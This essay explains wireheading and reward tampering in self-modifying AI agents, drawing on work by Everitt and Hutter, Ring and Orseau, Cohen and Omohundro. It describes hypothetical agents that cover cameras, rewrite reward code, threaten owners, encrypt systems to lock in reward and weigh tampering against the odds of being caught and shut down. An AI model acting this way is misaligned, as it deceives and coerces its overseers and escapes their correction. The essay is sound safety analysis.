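# Wireheading in self-modifying superintelligent agents: how maximising a reward could consume the biosphere

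## What is wireheading, and what does a machine maximise?

Wireheading occurs when an artificial intelligence system directly raises the measure of its own success instead of doing the work the measure is meant to track. Some argue that a superintelligent machine, after taking control of the measure, would keep acquiring matter, energy and computing power, either to raise the number further or to prevent anyone from ever lowering it. It would use forests, oceans and people as raw material, even if it had no hostility towards them.

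*Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) lists several ways a capable machine might wirehead. It could turn all the matter in the universe into memory so that it can store an ever larger number, or it could subdue or kill everybody because people might interfere with its reward. A much less dangerous machine would feed itself counterfeit reward and do nothing else, wasting the money invested in it but causing little other harm. Most of the dispute is about whether this last machine would turn into either of the others.

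A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms humans at nearly every cognitive task. Self-modification means an agent changing its own program, including its goals, its reward function or its way of choosing actions. This is possible because, as *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) stresses, a real machine is a physical system like any other, with parts that can change. Computronium is hypothetical matter arranged to do as much computation as physics allows. In the wireheading argument, a machine short of computing power might turn living matter into computronium.

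### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gets a machine to do a task by scoring its behaviour. The agent is the program that makes the decisions. At each time step it takes an action, the world changes, and the agent receives an observation from its sensors and a number called the reward signal. The reward function is the rule or program that computes this number from information about the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Nobody tells the agent how to move a diamond, so it has to find a way of acting that scores well.

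Rewards arrive at every step, so the agent needs some way of weighing a small reward now against a large one later. The usual method multiplies each later step's reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and adds everything up:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose a laboratory puts an AI agent in charge of its experiments. At each step, a meter uses camera footage and instrument logs to give the agent a reward between 0, for no useful work, and 1, for as much useful work as the meter can register. Technicians check and adjust the meter from time to time. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an agent that receives 0.6 at every step has a discounted total of 0.6/(1 − 0.99), or 60. An agent that receives 1 at every step has a total of 100, the maximum possible. The designers want experiments, but the total depends only on the meter readings, so if the agent could hold the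 meter at 1 by some other means, its total would be 40 higher than if it received 0.6 at every step for doing experiments.

Textbook reinforcement learning rules out such means by assuming that the reward comes from outside and is always correct. Kumar and colleagues (2020) call this the secure feedback assumption in *REALab*, and point out that it fails once the agent and the feedback machinery belong to the same causally connected world. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had made the same point with a board game in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The score looks abstract, but a sensor or set of transistors has to compute it, and an agent with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with that hardware.

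### Two kinds of target

A reward maximiser is an agent that plans to maximise its total future reward signal. A utility function is the rule by which an agent ranks possible futures, and it can rank them by the state of the world instead of by a signal. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes a designer's preferences in this way, as a function over the successive states of the world, whereas its standard learning agent ranks futures by the discounted sum of the rewards it receives. The two rankings agree as long as the rewards accurately reflect the states.

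A reward maximiser and a utility maximiser behave differently when they can tamper with the meter. The laboratory's reward maximiser would jam the meter at 1, because doing so yields a total reward of 100 rather than 60. An agent whose utility function counts completed experiments would foresee that jamming the meter would mean no further experiments, so it would have no reason to do it. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) discusses a similar contrast in a cleaning robot. If the robot loses reward whenever it sees dirt, it can avoid the loss by closing its eyes. If its reward depends on what it believes about the room, closing its eyes gains it nothing, because not looking is no evidence that the dirt has gone.

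This changes the target but does not make an agent immune to wireheading. Majha and colleagues observe that the second robot might find where it stores the belief in memory and replace it with a more rewarding one. Everitt and Hutter had earlier constructed an example of an agent that deludes itself even though its utility function is over its own model of the world, in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

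Training a system with reward does not necessarily produce a reward maximiser. Training adjusts a program so that rewarded behaviour becomes more common, and the resulting program may or may not plan to get reward. According to a footnote in the forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, the reward function need not be the final goal of the system trained on it. The usual form of the argument about the biosphere requires an agent that plans to obtain the reward signal, and training with reward does not guarantee such an agent.

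### The rats and the word

In the early 1950s James Olds, a postdoctoral researcher at McGill University, was passing weak electric currents through electrodes in rats' brains when he noticed that one rat kept returning to the part of an open field where it had received the current. He and Peter Milner then built an apparatus that let the rat switch on the current by pressing a lever, and they published the result in 1954. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* reports that the rat worked at it energetically and persistently, and that X-rays put the tip of the electrode in or near the septal area, though nobody definitively confirmed the position. *Dopamine and Beyond* reports later work finding that rats will choose such stimulation over food and water. In Yampolskiy's retelling, the animals also crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, lost all interest in sex, sleep and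 eating, and died early.

The name comes from Larry Niven's novella "Death by Ecstasy" (1969), in which people called wireheads have an implant that feeds current to the pleasure centre of the brain. Most of them die because they neglect everything else. Artificial intelligence researchers adopted the word, but their use of it doesn't assume that machines feel pleasure. Yampolskiy says he knows of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain in the human sense. The laboratory's agent receives a number, and the question is only what it would do to get a higher one.

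The rats are a poor guide to that question in one respect, because a rat at a lever cannot consider whether the power will stay on or whether the experimenter will unplug the wire. Its wireheading therefore affects only the rat. The argument about superintelligence concerns an agent that could consider both risks and act on its conclusions.

### Where a reward can go wrong

A chain of physical parts connects the state of the world to the reward number that reaches the agent. Everitt and Hutter examined what the agent could tamper with at each link. They note that most of their examples are hypothetical.

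The chain that produces the reward begins with sensor data, which an agent can tamper with. Everitt and Hutter imagine a surveillance system that is rewarded as recorded crime falls and short-circuits its cameras so that every screen goes black. In the extreme version, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's "delusion box", the agent controls everything its sensors report.

A self-modifying agent could also change the program that computes its reward. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, did this. The program could change its own heuristics and goals in search of interesting discoveries. Lenat would leave it running overnight and sometimes find it shut down in the morning. Yampolskiy recounts, from Lenat's description, that Eurisko had altered its rules of judgement so that making no errors counted for as much as making discoveries. It could then meet its new standard by doing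 nothing until morning. Nothing in the account suggests that Eurisko planned to take over its reward; it came upon the edit while changing its own rules.

The number the program produces has to be stored in hardware. Everitt and Hutter describe an automated system administrator, trained by reward to keep a computer network healthy, which finds that a variable in memory correlates almost perfectly with its reward. It changes the variable, and its reward jumps by many orders of magnitude. Then it starts to encrypt the whole system with a secret key so that nothing can lower the variable again. The encryption matters more for the larger argument because the agent already has its reward and is acting only to keep it.

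An agent can also manipulate the people who give it feedback. In another of Everitt and Hutter's scenarios, a household robot receives its reward over an encrypted channel from a remote control that works only with its owner's fingerprint. Without tampering with the channel, the robot threatens to break one of the owner's records each time he gives it less than full marks. If engineers train the reward function on human judgements, an agent can also interfere with the training data. Everitt and Hutter give the example of an AI running a city government that learns to fill in the citizens' online feedback form and approves its own decisions.

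The agent in the laboratory could take any of the four routes. It could tape a photograph of a busy bench in front of a camera, rewrite the meter's program so that every input yields 1, overwrite the memory cell that holds the latest reading, or coax and frighten the technicians into adjusting the meter in its favour. Overwriting one reading raises the reward for only one step, as Everitt and Hutter note of the reward signal in general, while a new program in the meter may keep the reward high.

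Simulated agents do take such routes when somebody provides them. Aslanides (2017), in *AIXIjs*, built a grid world with an ordinary source of reward and one special tile that replaces the agent's reward signal with the largest whole number the programming language handles safely, about 10¹⁶. Majha and colleagues added tiles that corrupt the reward function, the observations, or the process that generates the observations. On grids from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20 squares, the agents sometimes missed these tiles when they planned only a short way ahead, but used them consistently when they planned far enough ahead. The experimenters supplied the tiles and built the agents to maximise reward, so the results illustrate the logic but are weak evidence of how often real systems would find such a route.

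### Wireheading and specification gaming

Reward hacking means getting high reward without doing what the designers intended. Specification gaming is reward hacking that exploits a flaw in what the designers chose to measure, without interfering with the measurement itself. In the standard example, an agent trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners kept circling to hit the same targets for points, crashing into other boats, instead of completing the race, even though the score counter worked correctly. Wireheading is reward hacking that interferes with how the reward is computed or delivered, or with the information it is based on. The technical literature often calls it reward tampering.

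The cleaning robot that closes its eyes doesn't fit neatly into either category. Its reward program is untouched and correctly reports that the camera shows no mess, but the robot has cut off the information that the program runs on. Amodei and colleagues class this as imperfect perception and keep "wireheading" for agents that tamper with the physical implementation of the reward. For Everitt and colleagues, an agent tampers with the input if it changes the relation between the observation and the relevant facts beyond the range that the designers intended. By this test, a robot that turns its head isn't tampering, but one that tapes little pictures of diamonds to its lens is, and by the same reasoning so is one that shuts its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. Their paper doesn't draw the boundary consistently, though, since it separates gaming from reward tampering at the start and later describes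 input tampering as a kind of gaming.

Other authors define wireheading differently. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) applies the term only to rewriting the source code of the reward function. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* applies it only to direct tampering with the reward signal and treats a changed reward function as something else, so the two definitions have no case in common. Majha and colleagues use a much broader definition that includes corrupted observations, functions, signals and beliefs. They conjecture that specification gaming is the only other way for an agent's goals to conflict with its designer's. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, also define wireheading broadly, and they give a practical reason to distinguish it from gaming. They argue that better specification of the objective can cure gaming but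 cannot stop an agent that controls the measurement. Stopping such an agent requires a design in which it cannot access its reward signal.

The broad definition fits the argument about the biosphere best, because it groups cases by what the agent still depends on. If the laboratory's agent discovers that the meter scores trivial experiments as highly as important ones, and so runs trivial ones all day, it is gaming the specification, but it still needs benches, reagents and a working meter. If it jams the meter at 1, its reward no longer depends on experiments. The rest of the world can then affect its total reward only by helping to keep the meter at 1 or by threatening to lower it.

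## Why would a capable agent take over its own reward?

The laboratory's agent would raise its discounted total from 60 to 100 by jamming the meter at 1, but it can do this only if it knows how. The theoretical case therefore depends on two claims, that a reward maximiser will tamper if it knows how and that a capable one will find out how. The older work deals almost entirely with the first claim and assumes the second by imagining an agent with unlimited computing power.

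### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a theoretical gold standard for reinforcement learning with a single agent, because it considers hypotheses of the most general kind. AIXI starts with no information about the world it is in. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis, where a program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs the observations and rewards that follow. It discards the programs that contradict what it has seen so far and gives each survivor q a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations count for most. The value of an action is then

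value = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (total future reward that q outputs after the action)

Each action's value is a sum over all the surviving programs, calculated on the assumption that AIXI will choose the best available action at every later step. AIXI takes the action with the highest value.

In this formula, reward is only a number that a program outputs, and no term represents how that number came about. Suppose AIXI runs the laboratory and gives most of its weight to programs in which taping a photograph over the camera makes the meter read 1. Those programs output a stream of 1s after the taping and a stream of 0.6s after honest work, so taping has the higher value.

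AIXI doesn't have to be certain that taping will work. If taping works with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent with nothing, it is worth 100p, compared with 60 for running experiments, so AIXI prefers it whenever p is above 0.6. If the agent must first give up ten steps' reward to prepare, taping is worth 100p × 0.99¹⁰, and p must be above about 0.66. If it must give up 51 steps' reward or more, then at this discount factor taping is worth less than running experiments even if it is sure to work.

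According to the online entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

AIXI might never learn of the trick, however. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, note that it does not in general explore enough to reach optimal behaviour even in the long run, and that a bad prior (the starting weights on its hypotheses) can make it perform poorly for ever. In an extreme case in *AIXIjs*, Aslanides gave a simplified relative of AIXI a strong but mistaken belief that the neighbouring squares were traps, where it would lose 5 points per step for ever. It lost only 1 point per step by waiting in the corner, so it stayed there for the whole run and never found out that the grid had no traps. An agent with a similar belief about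 touching the camera would leave the camera alone for the same reason. Extra exploration reduces the problem. For instance, the agent can pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and act for a while as though it were true.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what agents modelled on AIXI would do if they could rewrite their own observations. They split the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, which is the actual world, and a delusion box, which runs a program that turns each observation from that world into the one the agent receives. At first this program changes nothing. Each of the agent's actions combines an ordinary move in the inner environment with a new program for the box, so the agent can make the box output whatever it chooses. The box stands for any way an agent might tamper with its own inputs,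 such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents that predict and plan roughly as AIXI does. The agents differ in what they maximise and how they weight the future.

The reward-seeking agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observation. It programs the box to output a reward of 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau work out how sure it must be that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects per step without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), where they generously suppose that honest work would earn the full reward in any world that has no box. The agent therefore switches to the box, at the latest, when

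P > 1/(2 − r̄)

For the laboratory's agent, with r̄ at 0.6, this comes to about 0.71. This is higher than the 0.6 in the taping example because of the generous assumption about honest work. An agent that already earns 0.99 per step honestly would need to be about 99% sure of the box, while one that earns almost nothing would need to be just over 50% sure.

The goal-seeking agent gets one point of utility when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the point's value. It can have the box produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. If that series takes 10 steps and real success takes 20, the box is worth using when the probability that it works is above 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

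The prediction-seeking agent gets a point for each observation it predicts correctly. It would sometimes mispredict real observations, so it programs the box to replace them with a sequence it can predict without error. The goal-seeking agent also loses sight of the world, because it too has to replace real observations with invented ones. The reward-seeking agent needs to overwrite only the reward. It still receives all its other observations, so in the laboratory it could still see a technician walking towards the meter.

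Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, and observations that it wrote itself don't help because they are consistent with every world that contains a delusion box. It can learn which of those worlds it is in only from the inner environment. Ring and Orseau argue only that the optimal version of this agent, which already has full knowledge of its environment when it plans, will not use the box consistently, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

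Their explanation is that the other three agents have no inherent interest in the environment. Each seeks some inner value that the box can supply, whereas knowledge of the world has to come from the world. However, when Aslanides tested an agent with the knowledge-seeking agent's utility function in a grid that contained a source of random noise, it got stuck on the noise and stopped exploring, because random observations always remain improbable. A version that valued only the reduction in its own uncertainty explored normally.

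Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the delusion box a precise analogy to the original wireheading experiment with rats, because in both cases the subject's own action raises its reward. He considers the analogy exact only for reward-seeking agents. Other agents have no reward signal to raise, and some in his earlier examples do not delude themselves because their utility functions refer to a model of the world.

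Ring and Orseau support these results with arguments, and prove them only where they can. They assume the agent has already explored enough to give the box a high probability. In this part of their paper they also assume that nothing can destroy or alter the agent, so it risks nothing by using the box.

### A demonstration on a grid

*AIXIjs* uses a tampering tile to demonstrate the same preference in a running program. Nobody can run AIXI, so Aslanides used a simplified version that considers a limited set of possible grids and plans a few steps ahead. Aslanides and colleagues describe ordinary grids of this kind, in which the agent loses 1 point for stepping onto an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall, while a dispenser tile gives 100 points with a fixed probability at each step. The agent can sense only which adjacent squares are walls, so it has to find the dispenser by walking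 around.

At first the agent searched for the dispenser. It could plan six steps ahead, and once the tampering tile was within that range, it gave up the search and went straight there. From then on, every observation carried the tile's reward, around a hundred trillion times the dispenser's. Because the agent got this reward whatever it did, it no longer had any incentive to do anything useful.

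The agent turned towards the tile before it had ever stepped on it, so its model of the grid must already have included the tile's effect. The demonstration does not explain how an agent would discover such an effect, and neither do Ring and Orseau, who assume that their agents assign a high probability to the box. The grid also contained nobody who might undo the change, so the demonstration cannot show whether the agent would have defended it.

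### Learning from ambiguous rewards

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent would discover the possibility of tampering by asking where its reward comes from, and that it can "never disambiguate the message from the referent". Cohen explains the argument using the example of a magic box in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

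The magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits from the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Because the number is correct by assumption, nobody has chosen the wrong thing to measure. Cohen therefore dislikes calling the problem "specification gaming", which suggests that more careful specification would solve it.

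The agent can interpret its past rewards in two ways. On the intended reading, the reward equals the number on the box, while on the signal reading it equals the number the camera sees. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always been the same, so both readings fit the agent's whole history equally well. Collecting more data of this kind gives the agent no reason to drop either reading.

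A planning agent has a reason to find out which reading is right, because its best action depends on the answer. On the intended reading it should improve the world, while on the signal reading it would do better to control what the camera sees. It could test the two readings by putting a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera.

The agent's reward then follows the number on the paper, so the test favours the signal and refutes the intended reading. This result was almost inevitable, because the learning program receives only what arrives through the channel, and whenever the box and the channel disagree, the reward comes from the channel. Other possibilities remain, such as that the reward equals the number on a wire behind the camera, but each puts the source of reward closer to the agent and further from the state of the world.

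The gain from such a test can be large even if the agent thinks the signal reading is unlikely. Suppose the laboratory's agent gives the signal reading a probability of q and the intended reading the rest. To test the signal reading, it tapes a photograph over the camera for one step and forgoes that step's reward. If the signal reading is right, the agent can earn 100 instead of 60 from then on. If not, it goes back to work. Testing is worth 0.99 × (60 + 40q), compared with 60 for never testing, so the agent should test if q is above about 1.5%.

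### How safe are the assumptions?

This half of the argument rests on four assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its reward, plan rationally under uncertainty, have no strong built-in bias towards the intended reading, and be able to test its hypotheses with little loss of reward. Cohen and his colleagues add two further assumptions, which the argument so far does not depend on, to get from tampering to competition with people for energy. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises that step.

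Cohen defends the assumption about hypotheses with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to guess early what produces points, test its guesses, and use what it has learned in the remaining attempts. He grants that a system with a narrow task might not need to do any of this, because a fixed way of acting could be good enough. The assumption is therefore most plausible for agents that have to cope with new situations on their own.

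Rational planning includes understanding the value of information. Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that plan this way, but he doesn't treat this as certain, because he has designed an agent that violates the assumption.

The argument depends more on the assumption about bias. Cohen's exception is a program that plays chess. "I get reward when I win" is a very simple hypothesis, whereas the signal reading requires the program to represent a planet with a computer on it that simulates a chess game and issues rewards. The signal reading is so much more complex that a rational agent would spend no effort on it. But an agent that works in the real world already needs to understand cameras and computers for its job, so the claim that its reward comes from one of them adds little complexity.

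Under AIXI's weighting, if the two readings differ only in program length, each extra bit in the signal reading halves its odds. At the 1.5% threshold, the laboratory's agent would still test a signal reading that was 6 bits longer than the intended one, but not one that was 7 bits longer. The limit rises only slowly with patience. A discount factor of 0.9999, which multiplies the value of a constant reward by a hundred, raises it to 12 bits. A disadvantage of 20 bits would put the odds at about one in a million, and a test would then be worthwhile only for an agent that looked more than a million steps ahead. A strong enough bias against the signal reading would therefore defeat the argument even for a very patient agent. Nobody knows how many bits separate the two readings in a real trained system.

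One of the interviewers suggested that designers could create such a bias on purpose by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen pointed out that the designers would need some way of telling it, such as a button. The signal reading would then still fit the training rewards with an added condition, that the reward equals what the camera sees as long as nobody is pressing the button. The condition makes the reading somewhat longer, and Cohen would like to see research on whether such methods could stop an agent from considering it at all.

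Cohen thinks that a brilliant agent could usually devise a test that sacrifices little reward. It might not even have to interfere, since a smudge on the camera lens could make the two numbers differ by accident. But a test that people can notice may put much more reward at risk. If the technicians had a 5% chance of catching the laboratory's agent, and shut it down for good when they did, the agent would have to consider the signal reading at least about 9.5% likely for the test to be worthwhile. With a 40% chance of getting caught, the test would not be worthwhile even if the agent were sure of the signal reading.

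An agent with a short horizon also has less reason to test, because the experiment takes up a larger share of the time it cares about. An agent that counted only the next five rewards, without discounting, would test only if q were above 37.5%. Cohen accepts that the argument does not apply to sufficiently myopic agents.

In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he estimates how likely these assumptions are to hold for very advanced agents whose developers take no care to avoid them. He deliberately biased the estimates towards optimism.

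| Assumption | Cohen's odds that it fails for a sizeable share of such agents | Cohen's odds that it fails for at least 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Rational planning | 40% (for at least 40% of agents) | 5% |
| No strong bias towards the intended reading | 25% (for at least 35% of agents) | 3% |
| Cheap tests | 30% (for at least 30% of agents) | 3% |

These are one researcher's judgements and are not based on measurements. They still allow a considerable chance that many advanced agents will never run the test, and Cohen's worry is about the agents that do.

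### Does the argument describe anything that people train?

AIXI, the agents with the delusion box and the agent on the grid all maximise a quantity written into their definitions. Aslanides and colleagues stress that such algorithms are meant as models of rational behaviour, not as practical methods. Developers who train a neural network with reward don't write this aim into it, and the network may not plan to get reward at all.

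In the interview, one of the hosts raises this objection, citing Alex Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target*. He compares training to breeding dogs. A breeder who always picks the best performer from a litter will get dogs that are better and better at the task, but none of the dogs learns that there was a selection, let alone tries to win it.

One objection is that the agent would not form hypotheses about where reward comes from, because a system that isn't trying to get reward has no need to. Cohen answers that no system could collect reward far better than any person, across many unfamiliar settings, without trying to. In his video game examples, the agent has to watch the score, work out what raises it and act accordingly, which he regards as the same as deliberately maximising reward.

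This answer is less decisive than Cohen thinks. The example shows that a capable agent must use the score as evidence, but such an agent could still be pursuing something the score merely indicates, such as finishing the level. Cohen's own terminology allows for this, since he treats an agent that just wants to win at chess and an agent convinced that reward comes only from winning at chess as the same agent under two descriptions. In his terms, the critics claim that training strongly biases a system towards some interpretation of its reward other than the signal. They therefore reject the assumption about bias, and the dispute depends on what training does to real networks, which a thought experiment about video games cannot settle.

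Critics can also point out that natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and selects only among lives actually lived, so it has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training program with a model of the world could test a policy in imagined situations and correct it before they arise, so he expects better algorithms to leave less room for goals that merely correlate with reward. This forecast concerns future training methods and gives no reason to think that present systems already pursue reward.

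Trained systems can also learn to tamper with their reward without forming any hypothesis about it. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports experiments with PPO, a common training method that makes a network more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected. The agents received a satiation signal, which works like a sense of having had enough. They wireheaded in both tasks tested, even though the signal's total had a provable upper limit. Agents that could refill the signal themselves did worse at the task than agents with no signal, but a modest penalty for refilling it was enough to restore their performance.

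In training of this kind, trial and error replaces the deliberate test. A network that happens to try the refill gets the reward and becomes more likely to do it again. This works for tampering that takes few steps and brings reward immediately. An agent is much less likely to stumble on a plan that first reduces its reward for a long time, such as spending several months winning the technicians' trust to get access to the meter. For such plans, the argument still depends on the agent thinking ahead about its reward.

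## Does the ability to rewrite itself make wireheading more likely?

So far the laboratory's agent has reached its reward through a camera, a meter, a memory cell or a technician, all outside the program that makes its decisions. If it can edit that program, it has a more direct option, which is to leave the meter alone and change how it ranks possible futures so that a day spent doing nothing ranks highest.

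Some researchers think that a machine able to edit its own goal will eventually replace it with an easier one. Others think that a capable machine would guard its goal more carefully than anything else, because a successor with a different goal would work for something else. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that each side is right about a different kind of agent.

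### What an agent can reach by editing itself

Yampolskiy concludes that wireheading remains an unsolved problem for rational self-improving machines above a certain capacity, although he reports that most researchers expect such machines to choose not to wirehead. His historical evidence is Eurisko, a program that once assigned as much value to making no errors as to making discoveries.

Eurisko rated its rules by how often each had contributed to a good outcome. In a second episode, a rule arose that only searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. It then appeared to be partly responsible for anything good that happened in the system, so its own rating became very high.

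This rule falsified the records on which its rating depended, without discovering anything, and that counts as wireheading under the broad definition. It needed only permission to write to those records, and had no model of Eurisko and no plan. A program that keeps generating rules and favours those with high ratings will favour a rule like this once one turns up.

Lenat responded by separating the reward function from the code that Eurisko could modify. Yampolskiy expects this to work for systems below human level but to backfire with a superintelligent one. Such a system might break through the barrier or get a third party to do it. If it realised that its designers had deliberately limited its access, it might try to influence them by any means necessary. The barrier could also leave it less capable than an unrestricted rival.

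Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher who takes the other side in this dispute, agrees that barriers to self-modification won't work. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, he explains that an intelligent machine whose goal would benefit from an edit will treat any obstacle to it as a problem to solve (Omohundro, 2009). If designers gave the machine a revulsion to changing its own source code, it could build a separate program to do the forbidden computations, or add an interpreter on top of its code and make its changes there. He considers it hopeless to try to stop such systems from improving themselves, and thinks designers should ask what a self-improving system would want to change.

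### Why an agent might refuse to change its goal

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One of these is goal preservation. A planning agent tends to protect its present goal because a successor with a different goal would serve the present one less well.

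He applies this to wireheading in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. A chess machine's utility function is the number of games it will win over its whole future, and it keeps a count of its wins in memory. The equivalent of the rat pressing the lever would be to increase the count without playing. Before making such a change, the machine uses its model of the world to predict the result, and it predicts that it would spend its time increasing the count and win no more games. That future ranks very low by games won, so the machine will work hard to prevent it.

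Omohundro compares this kind of false success to counterfeit money. A forger gets money, which measures value, without producing anything of value, and a chess machine that increased its count would have counterfeit utility. Yudkowsky makes a similar point with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die, so he would refuse the pill if he correctly predicted its effect.

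The argument depends on the count in the chess example being only evidence of games won. In his talk, Omohundro considers a machine whose goal is instead to maximise the number in the register that stores the count. This machine would stop playing and increase the number, because its utility function ranks that future higher. His answer to wireheading is therefore to define the utility function in terms of what the designers want to happen in the world.

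According to a 2007 abstract on the website of the company Self-Aware Systems, almost all systems would protect their utility functions from modification and their utility measurement systems from corruption. An agent that wants to win at chess has reason to protect both, since a false count would mislead it about how well it was playing. If the agent instead wants a large number in the register, it has reason to protect only its utility function.

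Goal preservation has exceptions. In the talk, Omohundro describes three:

- An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for instance by counting the time during which the stored function has the value zero. The best way to satisfy it is to change it to zero.
- If the function takes up a lot of storage, the agent may delete parts that it never expects to use.
- An agent in a conflict may add a desire for retribution to its utility function and show this to an opponent, because a threat that it would really carry out is a better deterrent. Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman.

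Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds cases in which an agent accepts a changed goal to avoid something worse. A very poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might avoid being destroyed by accepting new goals that keep some of its old ones. Suppose an agent expects its owners to shut it down with probability s unless it accepts a goal that would halve its useful output. Refusing preserves a fraction 1 − s of the present value on average and accepting preserves half, so it should accept when s is above 0.5. In all these cases the agent still judges the change by its present goal.

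Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call Omohundro's arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical. *AI prediction case study 5* offers people as possible counterexamples to the claim that intelligent agents in general have the drives Omohundro describes. People do not maximise expected utility, they seldom try to become more rational, and some deliberately avoid it. People cannot edit their own source code, so they are weak evidence about machines that can. But the comparison suggests that intelligence alone does not produce a clear and stable utility function.

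Omohundro expects self-improving machines to become more consistent because inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles without ever being better off by its own values, and a competitor could charge it at every stage. Markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that a rival is exploiting, whereas a self-improving machine could look for all of them. This is a fair reason to expect consistency, but not a reason to expect one goal over another. For example, an agent that consistently ranks futures by a meter reading has no circular preferences to exploit.

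### A machine that has to prove its edits are useful

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a hypothetical program that follows a strict version of goal preservation. The program can rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful according to its present utility function.

The Gödel machine starts with a problem-solving program, which can be an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what is known about the environment, and the utility function. It generates candidate rewrites and proofs until it proves that making one of the rewrites now would give higher utility than leaving the program as it is. The machine then makes that rewrite, which may replace all of its code, including the proof searcher.

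If the machine keeps its current program, it continues to search and may find a better rewrite later. The value of waiting includes these possible discoveries, so a proof that the present rewrite is better than waiting also shows that it isn't worth searching for a better one first.

The machine has to ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named it, showed that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so there may be useful rewrites for which no proof exists. A machine with limited time and memory will miss others. These limits make the machine cautious about changing its goal, because it keeps its existing code when it cannot prove that a rewrite is better.

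The protection applies to whatever utility function the axioms contain, however, and Schmidhuber's typical example is

utility = expected value of r(now) + … + r(T)

where r is the reward input at each step and T is the end of the machine's life. A Gödel machine with this utility function is a reward maximiser. It will not replace the function with an easier one unless it can prove that doing so will bring in more reward as it counts reward now. But if its axioms let it prove that it would receive more reward after covering a camera, the same rule would allow a rewrite that made it cover the camera.

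One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms shows how much depends on the description of the hardware. The machine's total reward rises by 3 whenever two memory bits that carry signals from outside are both 1. He assumes that only external inputs can change these bits, so the machine cannot set them itself, but it could still arrange for the outside world to send two 1s at every step. If a real machine could change the bits without external input, the axiom would be false, and the proofs would no longer reliably predict the effects of the machine's edits.

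### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt and colleagues studied when Omohundro's argument holds. In their model, each action has one part that affects the world and another that selects the utility function, or the way of choosing actions, that the agent will have at the next step. The agent can make any such change at any time. This exaggerates what real systems can do, but if even this agent makes no harmful changes, an agent with fewer options won't either. Utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step, and the researchers measure performance by the agent's original utility function.

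Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model, because a program that learns by a fixed rule changes its responses but not the rule.

Their main example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. The interface has a bug through which the agent can submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Whether it would submit the command depends on how it calculates the value of doing so. They consider three ways:

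- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function that it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts its own later actions as though no edit could change them.
- A realistic agent also scores the future with its present utility function, and it correctly predicts how its edited successor would act.

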